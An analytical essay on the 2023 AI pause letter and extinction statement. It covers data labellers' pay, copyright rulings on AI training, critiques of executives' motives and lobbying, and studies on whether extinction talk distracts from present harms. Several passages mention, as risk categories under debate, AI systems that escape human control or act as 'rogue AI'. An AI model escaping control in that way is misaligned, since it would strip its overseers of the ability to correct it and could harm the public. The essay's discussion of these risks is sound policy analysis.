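Kenyan data workers have since organised. Ephantus Kanyugi and nine others formed a collective at the end of 2023, hoping to start a trade union. That proved difficult in Kenya, and in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Kanyugi told AFP (2025) that labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, and that nobody provided mental health support. AFP noted that Kenya had no law regulating data annotation. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, the association's secretary called this "a loophole" that technology companies use.

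Reliable figures on pay are scarce. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports early results from a survey conducted with the association, which by then had 1,100 members. The 57 respondents had earned an average of around $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer. Sama's junior labellers on the OpenAI project had received about $240 a month in basic salary and bonus. The figures are not adjusted for hours, but they give no sign that pay has risen.

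In the survey, after adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and no women earned what WageIndicator calls a living tariff, which adds the costs of self-employment, such as internet access and insurance, to the cost of living. So for most respondents, the legal minimum did not cover their costs. The sample is small, and people volunteered for it while Meta was ending its contract with Sama, which left more than 1,000 workers without jobs. The timing may partly explain why nine in ten respondents said they were worried about their future.

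Evidence from outside Kenya is similar. Silva identified at least 30 firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, had assessed only four of them. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and none guaranteed a living wage. Two of the suppliers, Appen and Scale AI, replied that they now ensure workers earn at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI called Fairwork's scoring too subjective. In January 2026, workers at a Meta contractor in Dublin went on strike for union recognition and better pay. The Standard (2026) reported that in June the Data Labelers Association and other Kenyan groups were hoping that governments, employers and workers would agree on an international convention for platform work.

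### What courts have said about copying

Writers have had more success than data workers, but only on part of their complaint. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train its chatbot, Claude, was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval in July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement, which covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each.

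Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the publisher normally takes half the money where a publishing contract is still in force. The publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million. The settlement excludes books without a properly registered copyright, and a class member has appealed partly for that reason. People whose forum posts or family photographs developers scraped are even less likely than authors to qualify for a payment like this, since few of them will ever have registered a copyright.

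The settlement compensates rightsholders for piracy but does not establish that a company must pay to train on books it obtained lawfully. Alsup's ruling also binds no other judge, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that his ruling and one from the same month in a case against Meta each depended on their particular facts.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on different facts. ROSS Intelligence had used material from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a competing search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, thinks the ruling should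 worry chatbot companies, as Madigan (2026) argued on its website in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. ROSS wanted to compete directly with the company whose material it used, and a chatbot maker could argue that its own purpose is different. The general question of whether AI training is fair use was still open in November 2026, according to Lachlan Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

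"Stolen data" is thus a fair description of the pirated books and a contested one for most other training data. But the objection was also about consent. Even if every court eventually accepts training as fair use, that will not show that anyone consented, because fair use does not require permission.

### Should the letters have mentioned these harms?

The weak version of the objection is that the organisers should have mentioned data workers and copying because these harms are serious and already happening. The strong version is that these harms have the same cause as the feared catastrophe, the concentrated power of a few companies, so a letter that omits them misdescribes the danger.

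One reply is that a short statement about one risk need not list others. The Center for AI Safety had anticipated the complaint. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the preamble to the extinction statement acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" before singling out some of the most severe. Popular Science quotes Hendrycks as saying that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

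This reply works well against the weak version when applied to the extinction statement, just as a one-sentence warning about nuclear war would not be expected to mention the working conditions of uranium miners. It works less well for the pause letter, which runs to several hundred words, covers propaganda, jobs and democracy, and ends with seven proposals for governments. The letter had room for a clause on labour and consent, and the Pro-Human Declaration of 2026 has clauses on both.

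A statement that the critics themselves signed in June 2023 also counts against the weak version. Members of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, published the five-sentence text. They wrote that their research had "long anticipated" the harms of AI, from biased algorithms that deny people healthcare to misinformation, and urged policymakers to use existing tools. Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor signed, as did Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. The statement mentions neither data workers nor the taking of data, so its signers evidently accepted that a short text can leave out harms they care about.

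Some people who had signed the pause letter, including the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Vincent Conitzer, also signed the FAccT statement, which takes no position on extinction. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, who also signed the statement, agreed with a working group she belonged to that present harms and uncertain future ones both deserved urgent attention.

Gebru had already signed another letter in May, with 15 other women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) quotes their complaint that technology executives had long defined how the media cover the risks. They wanted journalists and lawmakers to consult the communities that AI harms most. The two texts suggest that many critics cared more about who was speaking and what governments could do immediately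 than about a complete list of harms.

### Do the harms share a cause?

Brevity does not answer the strong version of the objection, because a short description can still be wrong. In a 2023 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli wrote that "any present or future harms caused by AI" result from deliberate human decisions, as companies pursue profit and try to concentrate power. If they are right, a warning that presents the danger as a property of the technology will lead people to look for a technical solution when they should be asking who can restrain the companies.

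There is good evidence that concentrated power harms data workers. Silva found that a single client can provide between 14% and 48% of a supplier's revenue. Appen workers training Google's AI model won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, citing efficiency. In June 2025 Meta announced it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google and other customers left, and a month later Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI said no evidence linked Meta's investment to workers' earnings or opportunities.

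There is less evidence that the same power would produce a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues suggested one link, arguing that companies could not spread harmful technology so quickly if they could not exploit workers. This is doubtful for OpenAI, whose contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 at most and which was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion in January 2023. Paying ten times as much for the labelling would have cost it about $2 million. Higher pay across the whole industry would cost far more, but a company with such backing could probably still afford it. Data may offer more leverage, since a duty to get permission from every writer could slow developers considerably, whereas a $1.5 billion settlement did not take Claude off the market.

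The danger also has a technical side, which the strong version leaves out. A public laboratory that paid its labellers well and licensed all its data could still build a system it was unable to control. Competition between powerful companies makes this more likely because it rewards haste, but concentrated power is only part of the cause. The Future of Life Institute recognised this part in its pause letter, where it blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and wrote that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". On this evidence, the letter's account of the danger was incomplete, but it did not hide the companies' role.

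The omission matters more because the Institute asked laboratories to concentrate on making existing systems safer and more accurate, which is partly what the labellers in Nairobi had been doing. More safety work of that kind would mean more people reading descriptions of abuse, and the letter contained no demand about their pay or treatment.

The extinction statement is harder to test because it gives no cause. Readers had to infer who was responsible from its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

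## May 2023: the extinction statement and the company chiefs who signed it

The heads of the leading AI laboratories did not sign the pause letter, which asked their companies to stop work. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. Critics had argued in March that a warning from outsiders might accidentally help the companies. After the companies' own chiefs joined academics in giving the warning, critics began to ask what the executives gained from the academics' support.

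According to Roose, the Center for AI Safety first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely. The statement then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed it. In its press release, the center listed the three chief executives first among the notable signatories, above the people who wrote the standard textbooks and three winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. It also pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

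The three executives had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss regulation, and Altman had asked the Senate for government intervention. DW noted that the statement's release coincided with a meeting between American and European officials on AI rules.

The executives also found it easier to sign a statement that didn't commit them to anything. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, recalled that Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement had even less nuance, but it didn't call for a pause. Meyer thought the lack of detail strongly appealed to the executives, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful and left their companies free to do as they liked. That is a guess about their motives, but it fits Altman's criticism of the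 earlier letter.

### How a scholar's name could help a company

The public has reason to discount a chief executive's warning that his product might end humanity, because he could be boasting. A professor with no stake in the company has no such motive, so a professor's signature helps make the warning credible. If the public accepts it, the people who build the most advanced systems gain standing, because they seem to understand the danger best, and politicians will want their advice. The executives can then use that standing to press for rules that suit them. The likely result is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules.

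Unlike the hype argument, this credibility objection applies even if the statement is entirely true. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College in London, raised it in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Science Media Centre's collection of comments for journalists. He wrote that it was prudent to treat superintelligent machines as a threat to our existence unless someone could prove that they could not eliminate humanity. But he also found it unusual for technology leaders to ask for more regulation of their own business, and advised people to be "alert for some anti-competitive special pleading".

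His suspicion had a precedent. Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then taken part when legislators wrote the laws. It also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center's funding opaque and speculated about a link between its campaign and the executives' calls for regulation. The Center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding. The objection doesn't depend on Kantrowitz's speculation, since executives can benefit from a campaign they have not paid for.

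Direct evidence that any scholar refused to sign for this reason is harder to find. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, the law professor Ryan Calo and the computer scientist Nello Cristianini all criticised the statement in public, but none of them wrote in those criticisms that the Center had asked them to sign, or that they had declined because they did not want to lend the executives credibility. Calo perhaps came closest, since he distrusted the companies' interest in the warning, though he called some of the signatories mentors and friends. The credibility objection is therefore an inference from what the critics wrote about the signatories, and it may or may not have been anyone's motive for declining.

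### Lazar, Howard and Narayanan on who controls AI

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published the fullest early criticism, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the day of the statement. They thought the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" implied a machine acting on its own. They argued that people using AI negligently or maliciously could do anything a rogue machine could do, and were likely to do it much sooner.

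They wrote that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control a technology and use it to accumulate power and wealth. The industry leaders who signed were, they argued, "precisely the people best positioned to do just that", and the regulations those leaders were proposing would cement their power. The essay compares them to a Prometheus who wants to profit from bringing people fire and also wants people to trust him as the firefighter.

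Lazar and his co-authors also argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that this left the signatories with a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and call for their elimination. If they thought runaway AI was still some way off, as the three critics suspected most of them did, other risks were more urgent.

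The dilemma is too simple, because a distant danger can still require early work, and someone could sign the statement for that reason without wanting to close a data centre. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that artificial general intelligence was not imminent, but that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", since international negotiations take so long.

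The dilemma is harder for the executives to escape, since they could have stopped at least their own companies' work. Goudarzi (2023) also asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. Altman and two colleagues had published an answer eight days before the statement, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They argued that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits and that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work. This explains why a company might expect its own withdrawal to achieve little, but not why it had to release products as quickly as it did.

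The argument about rogue humans also supports the statement more than Lazar and colleagues seem to have intended. If a person with an AI system could cause a catastrophe sooner than a machine acting alone, the total danger from AI is larger and nearer, but governments would need to watch the people and firms that hold the technology, including the three companies whose chiefs had signed. Lazar and colleagues therefore wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones, and they wanted someone to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all.

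### Calo and Aitken on the companies' interests

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI, accepted that most of the signatories sincerely feared extinction. But in an essay for Undark, he argued that a public fixation on extinction would serve the industry in two ways.

The first is the cost of dealing with biased systems, surveillance, lost jobs and energy use, which takes staff and money that shareholders dislike paying for. Calo thought that mitigating the risk of extinction would in practice mean vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs, all of which would cost a company little by comparison.

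The second is that talk of extinction suggests AI has enormous potential. Other critics had described the marketing value of this, but Calo also saw a political use. If AI is so powerful, American policymakers may conclude that they cannot let underinvestment or overregulation put China ahead. He concluded that the warning gives more prestige to those who work most closely with AI and supports lighter rules, which they would welcome.

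Calo's forecast about cost was only partly right about OpenAI's plan of 22 May, which included an international authority that could inspect laboratories, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their systems. Such an authority would cost a company far more than a few workshops, but only in the future, whereas Calo wanted companies to bear costs immediately.

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, was more concerned about interference with regulation already under way. She told the Science Media Centre that the big technology companies' warnings were "serving as a distraction technique". She said they encouraged people to hold AI accountable instead of the firms that design and deploy it, which she thought especially dangerous while governments were still drafting their rules. Scholars could decline to sign for this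 reason even if the executives were sincere, because a sincere warning can also be badly timed. Researchers have since tried to measure whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms.

### What 22 words commit a signatory to

The statement's vagueness is a separate objection that would apply even if no executive had signed. Its single sentence assumes that AI poses some risk of extinction and asserts that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories accept both claims but do not commit to a probability, date, cause or remedy.

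Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the statement was "certainly well-intentioned" but did not indicate which scenario could lead to the extinction of eight billion people. He ruled out unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination as possible causes. If the staff of the Center for AI Safety had a specific path in mind, he thought it was up to them to explain it. He noted that senators had twice asked Altman for his worst case, and that Altman had replied only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

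Experts who read the statement that week disagreed about what it meant. Lazar and his co-authors thought it implied a rogue machine. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer at the University of Surrey, read it as "an indictment of malicious or neglectful use" and thought it more realistic than the headlines. He gave the example of drug-discovery software that someone could use to develop chemical weapons, which the 22-word statement does not mention. He may have been thinking of the Center's website. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Center divided the risks of AI into eight categories, including AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation and machines that escape human control.

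The word "priority" was just as open to interpretation. Lazar and his co-authors took a global priority to be one of the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. Bruce Schneier, who signed, took the statement to mean only that the world should put as much effort into AI as it puts into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar".

Schneier soon admitted that he had overlooked the word "extinction". His mistake is easier to understand because the statement presupposes, in a noun phrase, that AI might cause extinction, and asserts only how that risk should rank. A reader deciding whether to agree with the ranking can accept the presupposition without noticing.

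His opinions were close to those of the statement's critics. He quoted Lazar and his co-authors and agreed that runaway AI was some way off and that more urgent risks should carry more weight. In a 2018 book he had described fear of AI as "a mirror of our own society" more than a sign of what was coming. He worried that AI and robots act directly on the physical world, and that a single flaw can affect every machine of the same type. With these opinions, he could reasonably have signed the FAccT conference's statement on present harms, but for two days newspapers counted him among those warning of extinction.

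Another prominent signatory, the astronomer Martin Rees, soon qualified his support. *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science* (Durrani, 2023) reported that he was less worried about "some super-intelligent ‘takeover’" than about other dangers. Two people cannot show how common such reservations were among more than 350 signatories, but they do show that some signatories disagreed about the risk the statement named. This matters because the Center wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. If signatories had different risks in mind, a reader of the list could not know how many experts feared any one of them.

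Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended the statement's brevity. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and the Center wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the remedies. He told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text, and that he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policy. So the organisers knew that the signatories disagreed and chose a text that would not show it. This was a sensible way to start a discussion, but a poor way to report what experts believed, because the public would see only the agreement.

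In June 2023, the Center explained the dangers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which sorted them into four categories: malicious use, competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents in the organisations that build them, and rogue AI. The paper partly answers Cristianini, who had asked for scenarios, but nobody who signed the statement in May had endorsed it.

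Cristianini and the signatories also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who signed both 2023 texts, later placed it on people who feel sure there is no danger. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he complained that many of them offer "no convincing chain of reasoning" for their confidence, and he argued that decision theory recommends precaution under such uncertainty.

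How much proof a warning needs depends on what its signatories want done. Bengio's standard seems right when they ask governments to study a danger, since it would be odd to demand a finished explanation before paying for research. Cristianini's seems right when they ask for particular rules, because the appropriate rules depend on the danger. A government that fears engineered weapons would control access to models and laboratory supplies, whereas one that fears rogue machines would test systems before anyone trained or released a stronger one. The statement's signatories asked for a "global priority", which falls somewhere between these requests, and the executives among them had their own ideas about which rules should follow.

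### What the companies asked for in 2023

Altman's main public request was that the government require makers of the most advanced models to obtain a licence. He supported this idea before the Senate on 16 May and told senators that government intervention would be "critical". Six days later OpenAI proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would supervise any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

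A licence can protect the companies that already have one. A large firm can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and security over many customers, while a newcomer has to pay much of it before it has any customers. Officials who lack expertise may also ask the established companies to help write the tests. Lazar and his co-authors presumably had this in mind when they wrote that the proposed rules would cement the executives' power, though their essay does not explain how.

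OpenAI tried to limit this effect. It wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Small developers would therefore have had little to fear, and companies about to catch up with OpenAI would have had the most to lose. But the threshold would also have exempted everything then on sale. OpenAI wrote that the risks of current systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies and that society's likely approaches to them seemed appropriate. It also wanted the proposed authority to focus on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

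The European Union was meanwhile writing rules for systems already in use. In London on 24 May, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the proposed AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that he objected because the draft might label ChatGPT and GPT-4 "high risk", a category with additional safety requirements. Altman called the law "not inherently flawed" but said there were technical limits to what OpenAI could do. DW quoted him calling the draft "overregulating" and saying he had heard it would "get pulled back". Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

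OpenAI had been making the same case in private. Perrigo (2023) obtained records of its lobbying through freedom of information requests and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified ChatGPT as high-risk for producing text that people might mistake for human writing. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions and job descriptions.

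The version of the Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so OpenAI may not have been solely responsible for the outcome.

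These records support part of the capture claim. Calo had predicted that the companies would favour easier rules, and OpenAI asked for lighter rules on the products it was selling while asking for strict supervision of machines that did not exist yet. A person can honestly think that GPT-3 was fairly safe and that its distant successors may not be, but holding both positions was also convenient for OpenAI.

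However, the European case does not support the first half of the credibility objection. OpenAI sent its white paper eight months before the extinction statement, so no scholar's signature on the statement could have helped it. The company also did not rely on fear. Chander said it had used arguments about the "utility and public benefit of AI", and its central claim in Brussels was that its systems were not especially dangerous. Legislators seem to have listened because OpenAI was an important company with technical knowledge, and that would have been true without the Center's list.

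### From licences to election spending

By 2025 Altman had stopped asking for licences. At a Senate hearing that May, according to Tech Policy Press, he said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether a federal agency should set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential, and the hearing was mostly about beating China. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry who had sat beside Altman at the 2023 hearing, called the change an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025).

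This reversal complicates the prediction that executives would use the warning to obtain a licensing system that shut out their rivals, since Altman argued against such a system at the 2025 Senate hearing. Calo's prediction about China fits the hearing better, although the senators were worried about losing an economic and strategic race and did not need talk of extinction to persuade them. Altman's support for regulation did not last, which is a simpler reason why a scholar might have been cautious about signing beside him in 2023.

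Since then the companies have mostly sought influence with money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Much of this money goes to super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) reported that Brockman was helping to fund one that wanted federal law to override state AI laws. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found a jump in lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

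The companies do not all want the same thing. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, wrote that the election spending reflected political divisions within the industry. Most of the evidence about broken or convenient promises concerns Altman and OpenAI, and it would be unfair to assume that Hassabis and Amodei shared Altman's aims because they signed the same statement.

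Altman has also become friendlier to one kind of oversight. In September 2026, he called the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model "a productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The review was voluntary, unlike the vetting he had opposed the year before.

Critics were therefore right that the companies would try to shape the rules, but there is much less evidence that academics' signatures helped them do it. A company that can give millions to a super PAC has little need for a professor's endorsement. Endorsements may have mattered more in spring 2023, when politicians were forming their first impressions of the executives, but Altman had already testified to the Senate and met the president by the time the statement was published.

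### Signatories with nothing to sell

The warning is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch because many of the signatories had no product to advertise. Hinton had given up a job at Google. Bill McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change for decades, risked drawing attention away from his own cause. When Meyer asked him why he had signed, he said that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

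The credibility objection depends on signatories like McKibben and Hinton, so their presence doesn't answer it. Executives gain nothing from the support of other executives, whom the public also distrusts. They need to sign alongside people who are honest and have no financial interest, and the more obviously McKibben and Hinton meet that description, the more their names help the executives. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, rejected the statement as "a form of bluffing" by people who were essentially shouting "hold me back!", but he told Popular Science that most of the signatories meant well.

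Hendrycks's best-known reply is that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. This answers critics who think the Center chose the wrong risk, but someone who accepts that society can manage several risks at once may still ask why Altman should be one of the people to announce them.

His better argument is that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. A company cannot easily dismiss a danger as science fiction after its chief executive has signed a sentence comparing it to nuclear war. Employees who share the fear can raise it at work more easily, and legislators can cite the signature when the company opposes a law. If scholars had kept the executives off the list, they would have lost these advantages, and opponents could have replied that the people who build AI were not worried.

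Altman gained little by signing, because he had told the Senate two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong", and OpenAI had since published a post that mentioned existential risk. To show in 2025 how far Altman had moved, Marcus quoted the Senate testimony, in which Altman had endorsed government intervention. The 22-word extinction statement would have been less useful to Marcus because it contains no promise, so Altman could oppose compulsory vetting in 2025 without contradicting it.

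## 2023 to 2025: does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Mhairi Aitken's remark that the companies' warnings were a "distraction technique" was one version of a complaint that became common in the summer of 2023. In June, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker said she was most concerned about "where the spotlight isn't", meaning people who lose a job, a loan or parole because of a biased algorithm, a harm few technology executives need to fear.

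The fullest statement of the objection came from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and other AI researchers, one of them a vice-president at Google. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics can study only some of the possible risks, and funders have to choose. Public attention also tends to concentrate on one issue, because people take cues from one another about what to worry about. The paper concluded that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. It also warned that laws written with superintelligence in mind may fit present problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation but also make it harder to inspect AI systems or prevent monopolies.

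The word "necessarily" is too strong, because the share of attention that goes to AI can grow even though total attention is limited. Richards and colleagues themselves worried that extinction talk would draw attention from climate change and pandemics. If the added attention comes from those issues, the victims of biased algorithms don't lose any. The fear of extinction also need not have caused the rush of investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could have caused both.

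The objection is a factual claim, and it could be true of only some kinds of attention. Extinction talk might change what the public worries about, what newspapers cover, what funders pay for or what lawmakers do. Experiments have tested only the effect on public opinion.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

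The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions.

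Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how likely it was within ten years (likelihood) and how much it would matter if it happened (impact). The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings on average.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
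| Capability to cause existential harm, scale of 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, scale of 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, scale of 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, scale of 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

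Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the effects in the table were statistically significant: the two increases in existential capability on the five-point scale, and February's increase in immediate capability. The headlines increased fear of catastrophe, as distraction theorists would expect, but did not reliably reduce concern about anything else.

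Only one result favours the objection. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less, a drop of 0.42 points. Because this drop narrowly missed significance after correction (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05) and did not recur in June with a larger sample, it justifies repeating the experiment but not believing the objection.

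In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened. Even participants who read five alarming headlines put job losses and misinformation ahead of extinction, so it is hard to argue that the headlines distracted them from present harms.

However, participants who rate each risk separately can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and invited them to sign a petition, which comes closer to a choice, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings. The experiments also began eight months after the extinction statement, when the control group had probably already heard the warning, so they measured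 the effect of a few more headlines rather than that of a year of coverage.

Even a perfect survey of public concern would not explain budgets and laws, because officials also respond to the people who get meetings with them and to what other governments are doing. Voters could worry about biased algorithms as much as ever while a government spent its limited time on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, which leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted. When the University of Zurich announced the findings, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, a more cautious claim than the one in the article's title.

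### What newspapers covered

If extinction had dominated the news about AI, it should make up a large part of what journalists wrote about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) identified 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported a harm or risk from AI. An article could count towards several categories.

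| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Existential risk appeared somewhat more often in Europe and the Middle East (9% of articles) and in right-leaning outlets (9.1%, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones).

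These shares are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, sorted the harms. When Allaham and colleagues compared its labels with their own for 1,060 harms, about 15% were plainly wrong. They kept only categories in which the model had identified at least 70% of the relevant cases. Even if it missed 30% of the existential harms, their true share would be only about 10%.

The choice of articles is a bigger limitation. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and the newspapers that ministers and senators read often have paywalls. They also pooled nearly three years of coverage. The objection is mainly about a few months of 2023, and an average that includes most of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, could hide a sharp rise that summer.

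*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries. One of its categories, "AI safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20% of American articles that reported harms. The category includes both human extinction and ordinary malfunctions, so the share of articles about extinction was smaller. Within this category, left-leaning outlets mostly reported that chatbots were unreliable, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about the end of civilisation.

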